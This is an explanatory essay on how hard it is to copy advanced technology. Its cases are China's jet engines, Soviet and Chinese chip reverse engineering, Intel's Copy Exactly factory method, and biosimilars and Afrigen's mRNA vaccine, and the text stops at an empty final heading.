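China reportedly began the WS-10 in 1986 to match the AL-31, the Russian engine in the Su-27 fighter. Holderness and colleagues trace the Chinese engine to the Su-27 technology that Russia supplied in the 1990s. Russia licensed China to build the airframe and supplied entire assembly lines, and Russian engineers advised inside the factories. Other accounts trace the WS-10 to the CFM56, a French-American airliner engine. The designers could have started from one engine and borrowed from the other later. They also had experience from the WS-6, an earlier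 Chinese turbofan that the government had abandoned.

The first production engines were poor. In April 2009 the head of AVIC, China's state aviation company, called their quality unsatisfactory. According to press reports in 2010, the WS-10A needed an overhaul after about 30 hours, compared with 400 for the Russian AL-31. Some early faults came from using the AL-31's control system directly. Its Russian manufacturer reportedly refused to sell the source code, and China may have spent nearly 20 years writing its own.

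AVIC began a quality-control drive across its production chain in 2011. In 2018 Chinese state media reported that the engine's lifespan had risen from 800 to 1,500 hours, thanks to single-crystal blades that could withstand more heat. These lifespans are not comparable with the 30-hour figure, since an engine can go through several overhauls in its life.

The aircraft that use an engine are a better guide to its reliability. A twin-engine fighter can often get home on one engine, but a single-engine fighter has no spare. Andrea and Mauro Gilli, two scholars of military technology, point out in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that a failure probability of 0.1 percent is unacceptable in a single-engine aircraft. If that meant one failure per thousand flights, an air force with 100 such fighters, each flying 150 times a year, would have about 15 failures a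 year. China was fitting the WS-10 to the twin-engine J-11B soon after 2009, but the engine did not appear on what seem to be production examples of the single-engine J-10C until 2020, some 34 years after the WS-10 project began.

### The argument that imitation has become harder

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that a latecomer can no longer catch up cheaply by copying the leader's weapons, although this was more or less possible a century ago. Many scholars of international relations have assumed otherwise. Gilli and Gilli argue that growing complexity has raised two barriers.

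A copier needs a suitable industrial base before it can use what it has bought or stolen. Carmakers could switch to aircraft engines during the First World War because both used the same machine tools and skills, and Rolls-Royce was delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year of starting. Modern weapons need equipment and experience that few other industries have. In the Cold War, for example, Soviet spies learned how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to cut them.

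The other barrier is that more of the knowledge is now tacit and spread across more people. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, the first stealth aircraft, while more than 6,000 worked on the later F-35, so a defector from a project that size can supply only a fraction of what a copier needs. Mauro Gilli told the journalist Franz-Stefan Gady that stolen designs can be out of date and may leave out how to produce certain materials or fit the parts together. He said that impurities in a turbine blade casting or small differences in the width of cooling holes can cause a catastrophe.

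Gilli and Gilli write that combat aircraft have become more complex, going from hundreds of components in the 1930s to tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The early figures look low, since Soviet engineers found about 105,000 parts in the B-29, but that was a large bomber and such counts depend on whether they include fasteners. The growth in software is clearer, as the F-4 Phantom of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of code and the F-35 had 5.6 million by 2015.

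The main evidence is a comparison of two rising powers. Britain commissioned the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany matched it within three to five years despite a late start and divided leadership. When the fleets met at Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German shells hit their targets. China had far more help in imitating the F-22, the American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters, and China obtained an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia. Yet its J-20 entered service in 2017 with flaws in its stealth shaping and an underpowered stopgap engine. The intended engine, the WS-15, had exploded in a ground test in 2015, and three years later engineers reportedly still did not know why.

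Gilli and Gilli cite estimates of $100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and about $143 million for an F-22, and put China's saving at 14 to 20 percent. Those prices imply a saving of 16 to 30 percent. That is still modest for a country that had stolen so much, especially as the J-20 was the weaker aircraft. They add that when the US Air Force studied restarting F-22 production, six years after it had stopped, the estimated cost was $10 billion. Some of that would presumably have paid for tooling and suppliers, which any factory would need even if its staff remembered how to do the work.

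### How far Chinese engines have come

Germany was less far behind than China when it started copying. It had built modern warships for only a little over a decade, but Krupp was already among the world's best makers of armor plate, and German chemists led in propellants. China in the 1990s could build only combat aircraft of 1950s and 1960s Soviet design. Some of the contrast between the two cases therefore reflects how far behind each country was, and two cases are too few to separate this from the effect of complexity. By Gilli and Gilli's dates, the F-22 and the J-20 each took about 20 years to enter service, although China started far behind the United States.

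The strongest reply to this argument is China's progress since 2019. From about 2021, China fitted new J-20s with the WS-10C, an improved WS-10, in place of Russian engines. In late 2022, a production J-15, China's carrier-based fighter, appeared with the WS-10. The J-15 was the last Chinese-built combat aircraft to switch from the AL-31. The WS-15 flew on a J-20 in 2022. By 2026, it and the WS-20, a larger engine for transport aircraft, had reached initial production. Observers also saw a naval version of the WS-10 on new J-15s in 2026. China can now equip new fighters without buying Russian engines, which looked doubtful in 2019.

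This fits part of Gilli and Gilli's argument. They wrote that China was not bound to fail but could not catch up in a fraction of the usual time and cost, and the engines did take decades. Slow copying can still be worthwhile, though their argument can give the opposite impression. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) attributes most of the Chinese military's current capabilities to absorbing foreign technology, while noting that advanced technologies are hard to copy. An air force can also benefit greatly from an engine worse than the best American one.

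It is uncertain how much worse Chinese jet engines are. Holderness and colleagues estimated that they lasted at best a quarter as long as Western ones and had historically lagged by about 30 years. The WS-15 was still experimental at the time, so the gap may have narrowed since, but showing that an engine lasts takes years of running it.

### Where the progress came from

Samples probably contributed least to the later improvement. China had the Su-27 and its engines from the 1990s, yet the WS-10 still needed an overhaul every 30 hours in 2010, which suggests that studying them was not enough. The samples did give the designers a proven layout and a standard to test against, which must have saved them some failed designs.

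Documents, machines and people mattered more. Cheung and colleagues conclude that foreign transfers, together with a growing ability to absorb them, did more than anything else to revive China's defense industry as a whole. One route was joint ventures. In *A Chinese “Heart” for Large Civilian and Military Aircraft*, Collins and Erickson (2011) likened a joint venture with a leading engine maker to a 100-piece puzzle with 90 pieces already in place. They also reported that AVIC's commercial engine company hoped to recruit 40 percent of its new staff abroad. China's spies seem to have recognized the need for process knowledge too. Holderness and colleagues describe how one intelligence officer, Xu Yanjun, sought manufacturing data from employees of Western aerospace firms and tried to get them to talk to Chinese engineers.

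But foreign help had been available on and off since the 1950s, and the engines became dependable only after China began spending heavily on its own development. Gilli and Gilli estimate that China spent about $22 billion on a domestic fighter engine between 2010 and 2015, or around $4 billion a year. By Collins and Erickson's figures, the biggest spender among the three leading Western engine makers put roughly half that annual amount into research and development in 2010. The new blades and control software date from about the same period or later. In 2017 Chinese analysts concluded that relying on imitation instead of gradually building knowledge at home had held the industry back.

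Most likely, foreign engines, tools and teachers enabled China to make a bad modern engine, and its own testing and research accounted for most of the improvement after that. The evidence for this is mainly timing, and successful espionage would leave little public trace. The work was also not wholly domestic, since Chinese factories still cut their most complex engine parts on machine tools from countries such as Germany, Japan and Italy when Holderness and colleagues wrote.

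## Copying computer chips from their layout

A computer chip looks easier to copy than a turbine blade, because what it does depends mainly on the pattern of its circuit, which a good enough microscope can show. The chip is a sliver of silicon with up to billions of transistors, or tiny electrical switches, under several layers of metal wiring. A factory makes many chips at once on a round silicon wafer and then cuts them apart. For each layer, the factory lays down a film, coats it with a light-sensitive chemical, projects a pattern onto it through a stencil called a mask, and etches away the parts the pattern leaves exposed. The Soviet Union copied American chips for decades, but its chip industry stayed years behind the American one throughout.

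### Taking a chip apart

*The State-of-the-Art in IC Reverse Engineering* (2009), by Torrance and James, describes how their Canadian company, Chipworks, reverse-engineered chips commercially. Technicians dissolved the casing around the chip in acid that left the silicon unharmed. They then stripped the layers by etching and polishing, and photographed the circuit at each level. Exposing a layer destroyed those above it, so the laboratory prepared a separate specimen for every level. It also kept more than a hundred stripping recipes, because materials varied between factories.

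Software then stitches thousands of photographs per layer into one image and lines up the layers. Analysts mark every wire and transistor, partly with image recognition, and the software turns their marks into a circuit diagram. An experienced analyst still has to arrange the diagram so that a person can understand it. In one project, Chipworks traced a chip with 12,000 logic gates, which are small groups of transistors that each perform one logical operation, and repeated the tracing to catch mistakes. The staff also altered one connection with an ion beam, which let them read the encryption keys from the chip's memory. A simulation of the traced circuit gave the same outputs as the real chip.

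To learn how a factory made a chip, investigators cut through the chip and examine the edge with electron microscopes, using X-rays to identify the materials. On a Texas Instruments phone chip, Torrance and James measured metal layers 0.15 to 1.4 micrometers thick and an insulating film of only 2.2 nanometers. A cross-section can also preserve traces of particular manufacturing steps. In a Sony camera sensor, Torrance and James found that the factory had etched a film off only part of a transistor and used the rest as an anti-reflective coating.

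The order of the main steps is easier to recover from a chip than from a steel shaft, because the layers lie roughly in the order the factory added them. But the factory washes off the light-sensitive chemical after each use, and the many cleaning and inspection steps leave little or no trace. The thickness of a film doesn't reveal the temperature, pressure and gas flow that produced it, since several combinations can give the same thickness. The chip also contains no record of the settings engineers tried and rejected.

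This work is slow but feasible. TechInsights, a company that sells chip analyses, says a basic teardown may take weeks and a full circuit extraction several months.

### Why yield matters

A working chip gives little sign of the factory's yield, the share of its chips that work, but yield strongly affects what each chip costs to make. Suppose a wafer costs $9,000 to process and holds 100 chips. Each working chip costs $100 if 90 of them work, and $300 if only 30 do. The factory with the lower yield also needs three times as many wafers and three times as much machine time to fill the same order.

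Yield is hard to raise because every step can ruin the chip. If a process has 300 steps and each one independently ruins 1 percent of the chips, only about 5 percent survive, compared with about 74 percent if each step ruins 0.1 percent. A copier who does every step nearly as well as the original maker can therefore end up with a factory that is hardly worth running.

### The Soviet order to copy

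In the early 1960s the Soviet semiconductor specialist Boris Malin returned from a year of study in Pennsylvania with a Texas Instruments SN-51, one of the first integrated circuits on sale in the United States. Alexander Shokin, the official in charge of Soviet microelectronics, examined the chip under a microscope and told Malin and other engineers to copy it "one-for-one" within three months. The historian Chris Miller tells this story in *Chip War* (2022), quoted in CPU Shack's *Soviet's First Planar Integrated Circuits* (2025).

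Malin's department opened samples, copied the pattern of transistors and resistors, and made working drawings. According to CPU Shack, making the chip took more than 300 operations, all of which the department had to master from scratch. About 250 people worked on the problem, and organizing pilot production took them from 1962 to 1965. Regular production began only in 1969, about seven years after Texas Instruments had started making the chips in quantity. The Soviet series eventually included variants with no American counterpart, so the engineers evidently understood the circuit well enough to modify it, and the delay came mostly from building a factory that could make the chips.

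Copying became a habit in the Soviet chip industry. An essay reposted on Free Market Alternative (2022) reports that Western investigators repeatedly found replicas of Intel and Texas Instruments chips in Soviet military equipment. Soviet chipmaking tools used inches to make copying easier, whereas the builders of the Tu-4 had converted the B-29 to metric sizes and then struggled with the sheet metal. According to Asia Times (2022), engineers in the 1980s at Zelenograd, the closed city near Moscow where the industry was centered, wanted to develop their own design, but their superiors told them to copy an American chip used in aircraft radars instead.

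### How good the copies were

The copies generally worked. *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), a CIA assessment that was secret at the time, reported that two Soviet minicomputers modeled on the American PDP-11 line could run PDP-11 software without modification. But Soviet versions of American microprocessors appeared four to seven years after the originals, and the CIA thought that poor quality and low output put Soviet computer technology several more years behind.

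According to the CIA, Soviet engineers adapted American microprocessor designs to their own production methods rather than copying them exactly. They also relied heavily on designs that split a processor across several chips. A single chip is cheaper and more reliable, but harder to manufacture. The CIA attributed this preference to weak production. If so, Soviet factories limited which designs were worth copying.

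### Why the gap persisted

Soviet engineers could buy or steal each new American chip and open it, but its makers kept developing newer chips while the engineers copied it. The number of transistors that fit on a chip has historically doubled about every two years. At that rate, a perfect copy that takes five years to make has less than a fifth as many transistors as the newest original.

Low output made production harder to speed up. One market research firm estimated that companies outside the Communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The CIA suspected from fragmentary information that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times lower, which would mean 60,000 to 600,000. American manufacturers attributed much of their high yield to volume, because a factory that makes many chips quickly learns which steps ruin the most. A sample chip can't supply this knowledge,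 because the American factories had gained it from the chips they rejected.

Chipmaking machines probably helped the Soviet industry more than sample chips did. American officials estimated that it acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment between the early 1970s and the early 1980s. They also estimated that the Western lead in microelectronics fell from 10 or 12 years to between four and six over about the same period. Samples had been available all along, so the equipment more likely explains the improvement. However, these officials wanted tighter export controls, which gave them some reason to stress the equipment's importance.

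Even a complete factory did not guarantee production. In December 1976 a Japanese company handed over to the Soviets a plant in Yerevan for making plated-wire memory, an older technology that stored data on magnetically coated wires. The Soviets also received documentation that the CIA considered detailed enough to build more such plants. The plant was supposed to produce 120 million bits of memory a year, but it made fewer than 8 million in its first 18 months, less than 5 percent of the target for that period. The usual slow start of a new plant hardly explains so large a shortfall, which the CIA attributed to the poor quality of Soviet metals rather than to the Japanese machines.

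Miller puts more weight on the policy itself and on the economics of the industry. In Freethink's *Why the USSR and China fell behind the US*, he says that the Soviets succeeded in copying but lacked the large civilian market and international supply chains that let American firms grow and pay for research. The economist Kenneth Flamm (2024), in *Chip War*, a review of Miller's book, objects that Miller treats copying as one powerful official's bad judgment. Flamm writes that Western chip companies that tried to follow closely behind the leaders usually did badly too, because the cost of making a chip falls as a firm's total output grows.

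This objection affects how much blame copying deserves. Soviet-designed chips would have been made in the same factories, with the same metals and the same low output. Designing its own chips might have let the industry choose circuits that suited its machines, as the multi-chip processors did, and given its engineers more practice, but it would not by itself have raised the yield.

Flamm also warns that the CIA mostly compared chips on commercial sale, and notes that the National Security Agency, which specializes in electronic intelligence, had a higher opinion of Soviet microelectronics. In the mid-1980s the agency found key loggers, devices that record what a person types, hidden inside electric typewriters at the American embassy in Moscow. Some dated from the mid-1970s, and their circuits reportedly impressed the agency's engineers. Even so, such devices fit the CIA's findings, because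 a spy agency that needs only a few dozen excellent chips can throw away most of a wafer to get them, which a computer factory cannot afford to do.

### A Chinese phone chip in 2026

Modern investigators can recover far more from a chip than Malin's department could. One example is the Kirin 9030, a phone processor that the Chinese company Huawei designed and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, produced. Export controls have kept SMIC from buying extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print finer patterns than machines that use longer, deep ultraviolet wavelengths. When the chip appeared in late 2025, observers disagreed about which process SMIC had used. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) settled the question with measurements of the chip, which showed that SMIC had used N+3, a new version of its existing process. N+3 was still well behind the best-known processes of the next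 generation.

Ahmad and Wagner (2026) gave a more detailed public account in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, a teardown by the research firm SemiAnalysis. They compared the Kirin with a chip made on N6, an older process from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. By their measure, the Chinese process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter and the Taiwanese one about 108 million. The most closely spaced wires on the Chinese chip repeat every 32.5 nanometers.

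The investigators also worked out a step that had left no material behind. Current in these transistors flows through thin upright ridges of silicon called fins. The Kirin's fins are about 32 nanometers apart, too close for SMIC's machines to print directly. A manufacturer can get around this by printing coarser lines, coating their sides and removing the lines, which leaves two thin walls for each line. Repeating the process turns two walls into four. The printed lines are gone by the end, so the investigators had to infer their spacing from the fins.

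The uneven gaps between fins in the processor cores could have come from printed lines spaced alternately 110 and 120 nanometers apart, though that would have been an unusual and complicated method. The fins in a block of memory followed a different pattern, and both patterns fit a single set of lines 128 nanometers apart, since 128 divided by four is 32. Examining the memory thus helped the investigators choose between two processes that they could not tell apart from the cores alone.

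The numbers come from a few cuts, and Ahmad and Wagner call the smallest measurements approximate. They could tell whether a manufacturer had doubled or quadrupled the lines on a chip, but not what wavelength of light it had used. The belief that SMIC made the chip without EUV light therefore depends partly on knowing which machines SMIC could buy.

TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* goes further and reconstructs the sequence of manufacturing steps and the complete set of masks. This is more process knowledge than the Soviet experience might suggest a finished chip can reveal. A rival could learn from it which patterns to print and in roughly what order, but would still have to find settings that worked on its own machines.

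### Guesses about SMIC's yield

The measurements did not show what percentage of SMIC's chips work. A TechInsights analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware expected "significant yield challenges" because the process prints such closely spaced wires with deep ultraviolet light. This prediction is reasonable given the chip's structure, but it does not include a figure for the yield.

Other yield estimates come from outside the chip. TrendForce's *SMIC Posts Record $9.3B in 2025 Sales* (2026) linked yields on SMIC's advanced chips to pressure on its profit margins. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* reported the bank's forecast of a 30 percent yield for Huawei's AI processors, based on a snippet of the bank's report on social media. That figure is weak evidence, and it is for different chips from the Kirin.

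Chip size makes it risky to apply one chip's yield to another. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the share of chips that escape them is

*Y* = *e*^(−*AD*)

where *A* is the area of the chip and *D* is the average number of fatal defects per unit of area. The Kirin measures about 140 square millimeters. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 70 percent of Kirins work. With the same density of defects, about 36 percent of chips measuring 400 square millimeters would work, and about 18 percent of chips measuring 665.

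Those are roughly the sizes of the main computing chips in two generations of Huawei's AI processors. Epoch AI, a research organization, reports that Huawei went from the larger size to the smaller one as it grew more dependent on SMIC, and considers yield the likely reason. A product's design can therefore hint at yield, though Huawei may have had other reasons for the change. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) likewise predicts low yields for large chips on N+3, but presents this as a belief, not a measurement.

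### How Intel copies its own factories

Intel has also had to copy manufacturing processes from its development line to other factories, but unlike an outsider, it has the recipe, the machines' specifications and the engineers who wrote them. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, engineers at the receiving factories often changed the equipment or settings, either to improve them or to suit machines they already had. In *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output*, Gasser (1998) reviewed one generation of Intel's technology and concluded that such uncontrolled changes could limit output. In the following generation, a reliability problem delayed a new factory by three months, and matching the original yield took about a year.

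Intel then adopted a method called "Copy Exactly". In a talk published by STVP (2024), a Stanford entrepreneurship program, an Intel leader said every factory had the same equipment and recipe, and even the same paint and floor tiles. Many engineers disliked the rule because they wanted to adjust their own machines. When the 21 people at a meeting asked whether they could vote on it, he said they could, but that he had more votes than all of them combined.

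Intel's copying rule extended to the diameter of pipes and the number of bends in them. Its engineers had found that air pressure and the temperature of rinse water could affect the chips, and the length of a cooling hose had once caused a disaster. They could not reliably predict which differences would matter, so they copied nearly every detail. Tupolev refused most changes to his copy of the B-29 for similar reasons.

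Intel reported that two new factories using the method matched the development line's yield. Within two more generations of its technology, new factories routinely matched it from their first wafers. These are the company's own results, and its equipment and experience also changed between generations, so the method may not account for all of the improvement. But the earlier problems show that even an experienced manufacturer with a complete recipe could lose months by changing things that seemed harmless.

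Much of this points to engineers not knowing which details mattered, rather than to tacit knowledge. Anyone can measure a hose and write down its length, but Intel's engineers had not known that the length mattered. Copying everything let a factory get the right result without that understanding, and it worked largely because people could specify and check so many of the details.

Skill probably mattered as well. An Intel plant manager quoted on Kevin Meyer's blog said the method also covered what workers did and how they interacted with the machines. Engineers from the development line and the new factories inspected each other's operations and could pass on habits the documents left out. Intel copied the equipment, settings and working practices together, so no one can tell from its results how much each contributed.

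Having an original factory to compare with also made mistakes easier to find. When faults appeared in the fine metal wiring at one new factory, engineers reviewed the few known differences from the development line and looked for copying errors. Within a week they traced the problem to a typing mistake in a recipe, which someone with only the finished chip could not have checked.

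## Copying generic pills, biological drugs and the Moderna vaccine

Intel needed its own recipes and engineers, and even the right pipe bends, to copy a chip factory. A company can usually copy an ordinary pill without any of that, because a chemist can identify the active molecule completely. Biological drugs, which living cells produce, are much harder to copy. mRNA vaccines fall somewhere in between. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a small South African company, Afrigen, set out to make one like Moderna's without Moderna's help.

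### Generic pills

A molecule of ibuprofen has 33 atoms. Mass spectrometry gives the molecule's weight, and nuclear magnetic resonance shows which atoms are next to each other, so a good laboratory can work out the whole structure from a few pills. Any sample with the same structure is the same substance, regardless of who made it.

The copier can then look for another way to make the molecule that is cheap and that nobody has patented. For example, Boots, the British company that discovered ibuprofen, originally made it in six chemical steps, but in the 1990s a joint venture opened a plant in Texas that needed only three.

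The process still matters a little. Different manufacturing routes leave different trace impurities, and the same molecule can form different crystals, which affects how quickly a pill dissolves. In 1998 Abbott had to withdraw capsules of its HIV drug ritonavir because a less soluble crystal had begun to form in them. But a generic maker can test for both problems. It must also show that its pill delivers the drug to the body as the original does, usually by comparing drug levels in the blood of volunteers who take both versions. Under the standard rule, the 90 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the generic's levels to the original's must lie between 80 and 125 percent.

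By October 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved more than 30,000 generics but only 76 biosimilars, which are close copies of biological drugs, according to LatestLY's *USFDA Moves to Accelerate Biosimilar Development and Lower Drug Costs*. These totals exaggerate how much harder biological drugs are to copy, because many generics are versions of the same drug and Congress created the approval route for biosimilars only in 2009.

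### Why biological drugs vary

Many of the best-selling biological drugs are antibodies, Y-shaped proteins of roughly 20,000 atoms. A manufacturer typically inserts the gene for the antibody into hamster cells and grows the cells in large tanks. The gene determines the order of the amino acids, the protein's building blocks. The cells also attach chains of sugar to the protein, and the sugars they use depend partly on conditions in the tank, such as temperature, acidity and nutrients.

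Every vial of an antibody drug contains a mixture of slightly different molecules. An antibody has two matching halves. If each half can carry any of ten common sugar chains, and can either keep or lose one amino acid at its end, there are 20 versions of each half and 210 versions of the whole molecule. The original maker sells whatever mixture its process yields, within limits it has agreed with regulators.

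The reasoning behind the industry saying "the process is the product" is that if the mixture depends on the cells and the tank, a rival using different ones will make a different drug. Small changes to a biological drug have occasionally done serious harm. *Quality changes to approved biotherapeutic product* gives the example of erythropoietin, a hormone that stimulates red blood cell production. After its maker changed the formulation, more patients developed pure red cell aplasia, a condition in which the body almost stops making red cells.

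But the original makers often change their own processes, so the saying, taken literally, would mean that they keep replacing their drugs with new ones. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates drugs for the European Union, has allowed major process changes without new efficacy trials since the 1990s, according to its *Reflection paper on a tailored clinical approach in biosimilar development* (2026). Some companies have even replaced the master cell bank, the frozen stock of cells from which every production run starts. They had to show by laboratory analysis that the drug was highly similar before and after the change.

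*Impact of process parameters on IgG glycosylation in CHO systems* combines data on how bioreactor settings alter an antibody's sugars. Typical adjustments changed the sugars no more than they already varied between batches of marketed drugs. So the process shapes the product, but different processes can make products that work equally well in patients, and biosimilar makers depend on this.

### Finding a process from many lots

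A biosimilar maker has neither the original cells nor the original recipe. It buys the drug on the open market one lot (the output of one production run) at a time, often over several years. The company measures dozens of properties in each lot, including the sugars, the electrical charge of the molecules, the impurities, and how strongly the drug acts on cells in a dish. The European Medicines Agency wants at least 10 lots of the original tested and considers 15 to 30 often best. The company usually also has to test at least six lots of its own, made at commercial scale.

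For most of the important properties, the company then calculates a range from the original lots,

mean ± *x* × standard deviation

and tries to get its own lots inside it. The multiplier *x* is smaller for properties that matter more to patients. Suppose 20 lots of an antibody contain on average 6.0 percent of molecules without a sugar called fucose, with a standard deviation of 0.8. If *x* is 2, the copier has to stay between 4.4 and 7.6 percent. It picks a cell line that comes close and adjusts the feeding, temperature and purification until its lots fall within the range.

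Three lots would be far too few to estimate how much the product varies from lot to lot. If the values follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be six times the one the laboratory measured. With ten lots it could be about 1.8 times the measured value, and with thirty, 1.3 times. Lots can also share a batch of active ingredient, in which case ten vials with ten lot numbers may provide less information than ten independent lots would.

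Measuring ten lots of a drug, like measuring ten steel shafts, doesn't show how much variation the designer would accept. Regulators therefore treat the spread among the original lots as the limit. The EMA expects biosimilar lots within that spread to work just as well in patients, which is reasonable because patients have already taken the original lots. The copier may have to keep to a tighter range than safety requires, but it doesn't have to find the true limits by experiment.

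The copy must have the same order of amino acids as the original and closely match its protein content. EMA has seen several companies fail to match the original's levels in the blood because of differences in protein content that they discovered late. It advises measuring the content of several lots instead of relying on the label. When a property falls outside the range, the company can sometimes show that the difference is harmless. For instance, if the electrical charge differs because the copy has kept an amino acid that the original loses, the laboratory can remove it with an enzyme and check whether the difference disappears. If the company can't show that the difference is harmless, it may have to change its process.

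### When the original drug changes

In 2011 Martin Schiestl and colleagues published an analysis in *Nature Biotechnology* of many lots of three original biological drugs on sale between 2007 and 2010: Aranesp for anemia, rituximab for lymphoma and other diseases, and Enbrel for arthritis. According to GaBI Online's *Acceptable changes in quality for glycosylated biologicals*, the drugs varied in quality while their labels stayed the same. Schiestl worked for Sandoz, a biosimilar maker with an interest in showing that originals vary too.

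*On the achievable consistency of glycan distribution in biomanufacturing of therapeutic mAbs* reports that one sugar form fell from 50 to 30 percent of the total in Enbrel, while another rose from 0.4 to 1.2 percent in rituximab. It attributes both shifts to probable changes in manufacturing. Someone with a single vial of the older Enbrel would have taken 50 percent to be a property of the drug. Plotting lots from several years by date could have revealed a sudden step, which suggests a new process, or a gradual slope, which suggests that the old one was drifting.

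Many samples can contain information about the process that one sample does not, but this information is limited. A sudden shift in the data doesn't show what the manufacturer changed, and many changes cause no shift. According to *The First WHO International Standard for Adalimumab*, the makers of Humira and Remicade, two drugs for arthritis and other immune diseases, moved production between sites and scaled it up without altering product quality. However, *Impact of process parameters* cites Remicade as a drug with differences of more than ten percentage points between batches.

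A change in the original drug can also affect the results of a clinical trial. Herceptin, an antibody for breast cancer, works partly by attracting immune cells to the tumor, and it attracts them better when it lacks fucose. Biosimilar makers monitoring batches of Herceptin noticed that the share of molecules without fucose had fallen. *Influence of pneumatic transportation on the stability of monoclonal antibodies* describes two trials, each comparing Herceptin with a different biosimilar, in which the results fell outside the limits for equivalence in the direction that suggested the copy might be better. Further analysis traced this to the change in Herceptin.

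Such events seem rare. *Monoclonal antibody biosimilars for cancer treatment* found only two reports of unwanted drift among cancer antibodies. *On the achievable consistency* followed nearly 40 sugar forms in marketed antibodies over five years, and the largest fluctuation was about 4 percent. But there have been later cases, including Perjeta, another breast cancer drug. *Drifts in N-Linked Glycosylation Result in ADCC Potency Variation of Perjeta®* reports drift in lots sold in China between August 2020 and October 2021. A copier who had bought all its lots before then would have missed it, and EMA recommends that companies keep sampling however many lots they already have.

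### How much evidence regulators want

Until recently, most biosimilars needed a comparative efficacy study, a trial in which some patients get the original drug and others get the copy. FDA Law Blog's *The Tests They Are A-Changing* (2025) puts the average cost at $24 million and the duration at one to three years. These trials are poor at detecting small differences. If a drug helps 50 percent of patients and a flawed copy helps 45 percent, a trial would need roughly 3,100 patients to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A laboratory can detect a small change in the sugars attached to the drug's protein from a few vials.

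In October 2025 the FDA published draft guidance that would drop the efficacy study for most biosimilars. Mondaq's *FDA Proposes to Eliminate Comparative Clinical Efficiency Studies for Biosimilars* lists the conditions. The biosimilar and the original drug must both come from cloned cells, be highly pure and be possible to analyze thoroughly. Scientists must generally understand how the drug's measurable properties affect its efficacy. It must also be possible to compare the two drugs' blood levels meaningfully, which rules out some drugs that act only locally. The agency still listed the guidance as a draft in March 2026.

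That month the FDA also proposed to cut back the blood-level studies. Under the proposal, a company could use clinical data from outside the United States without running an extra study to link them to the American version of the drug. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that this could save about $20 million, or half of what a company spends on such studies.

Europe has gone further in dropping efficacy trials. The EMA adopted its paper on March 16, 2026, and generally no longer expects these trials for drugs that laboratories can characterize well. It still considers blood-level studies essential, and it may want an efficacy trial when a drug's mechanism is poorly understood, or for some hormones and enzymes with complicated sugars.

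Companies that make original drugs are more cautious. RAPS (2026) reported that their American trade group, PhRMA, wants to keep efficacy trials for novel complex products, such as antibodies with a toxic drug attached. PhRMA's members benefit when copies are expensive to develop, and biosimilar makers have the opposite interest. But PhRMA's argument has some merit, because scientists can compare only the properties they know to measure. FDA Law Blog adds that the American draft gives companies little help in judging whether their analysis will be enough.

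Both agencies now rely more on inspecting the product, but process knowledge is still necessary. The EMA will waive the trial only if the company has a validated manufacturing process that produces consistent lots.

### Afrigen's vaccine

An mRNA vaccine is a strand of genetic code inside a tiny bubble of fat. The patient's cells use the code to make a piece of the virus, which the immune system learns to recognize. *Vaccine cold chain and understanding what underpins vaccine security* notes that the bubble contains only four kinds of fat, or lipid, and that production does not require slow-growing cell lines. Enzymes copy the strand from a DNA template, so its makers avoid the variable sugars that complicate antibodies.

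In June 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) announced a hub to develop an mRNA vaccine against Covid-19 and teach manufacturers in poorer countries to make it. Afrigen, in Cape Town, was to develop the vaccine. Daily Maverick's *How a Cape Town company made an mRNA vaccine* reports that the organizers had hoped Moderna or Pfizer and BioNTech would share their technology, but they refused. WHO chose Moderna's vaccine as the model because more information about it was public and it did not have to be kept as cold. Moderna had also promised not to enforce its patents during the pandemic.

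The sequence of Moderna's mRNA, about 4,000 letters long, was public. Stanford researchers had read it in early 2021 from drops left in used vials and posted it online. Afrigen also knew the ingredients, which its chief executive, Petro Terblanche, said were the same as Moderna's, but it lacked the precise formula. "We don't know the ratios," she told Health Policy Watch in *Has South Africa Made Moderna's Vaccine*. A chemist with a vial can in principle measure how much of each lipid it contains, but can't tell from it how fast the factory mixed the lipids with the mRNA, which affects the size of the lipid bubbles.

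News reports often called the project reverse engineering. Terblanche preferred "innovating from a sequence", which is more accurate because Afrigen developed its own process and did not claim the result was Moderna's vaccine.

The University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg made the mRNA for the first batch. Its researchers had worked on RNA for six years, mostly as a possible treatment. They adapted their methods to vaccines and taught Afrigen to use them. Afrigen's scientists specialized in formulation, so they enclosed the mRNA in lipids, a step many people had expected to be a barrier. They bought enzymes and lipids from Europe and the United States, and foreign experts advised on making larger batches.

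The first laboratory batch was ready in the second week of January 2022, less than seven months after the hub began. Its size is unclear. Daily Maverick reports a couple of liters, but The Express Tribune's *In world first, South Africa's Afrigen makes mRNA Covid vaccine* describes batches of microliters (millionths of a liter). The smaller scale seems more likely, because Medicines Patent Pool's *Afrigen presents Advances in mRNA Vaccine Technology for Global Health* later described making one liter of mRNA as the next big step. In animals, Afrigen's vaccine suppressed the virus in the lungs as well as a commercial vaccine did.

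The later stages took much longer than Afrigen had planned. It aimed to have a certified facility by June 2022 and start testing the vaccine on people that November. By April 2023 the date for human tests had moved to early 2024, according to PharmaLive's *WHO launches mRNA vaccine hub in Cape Town*. South Africa's drug regulator did not certify the facility until May 2026, more than four years after the first batch. The certificate allows Afrigen to make products for early human trials, as Cullinan (2026) explains in *'Failure was Never an Option'*, but it is not an approval of the vaccine.

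### What held the vaccine up

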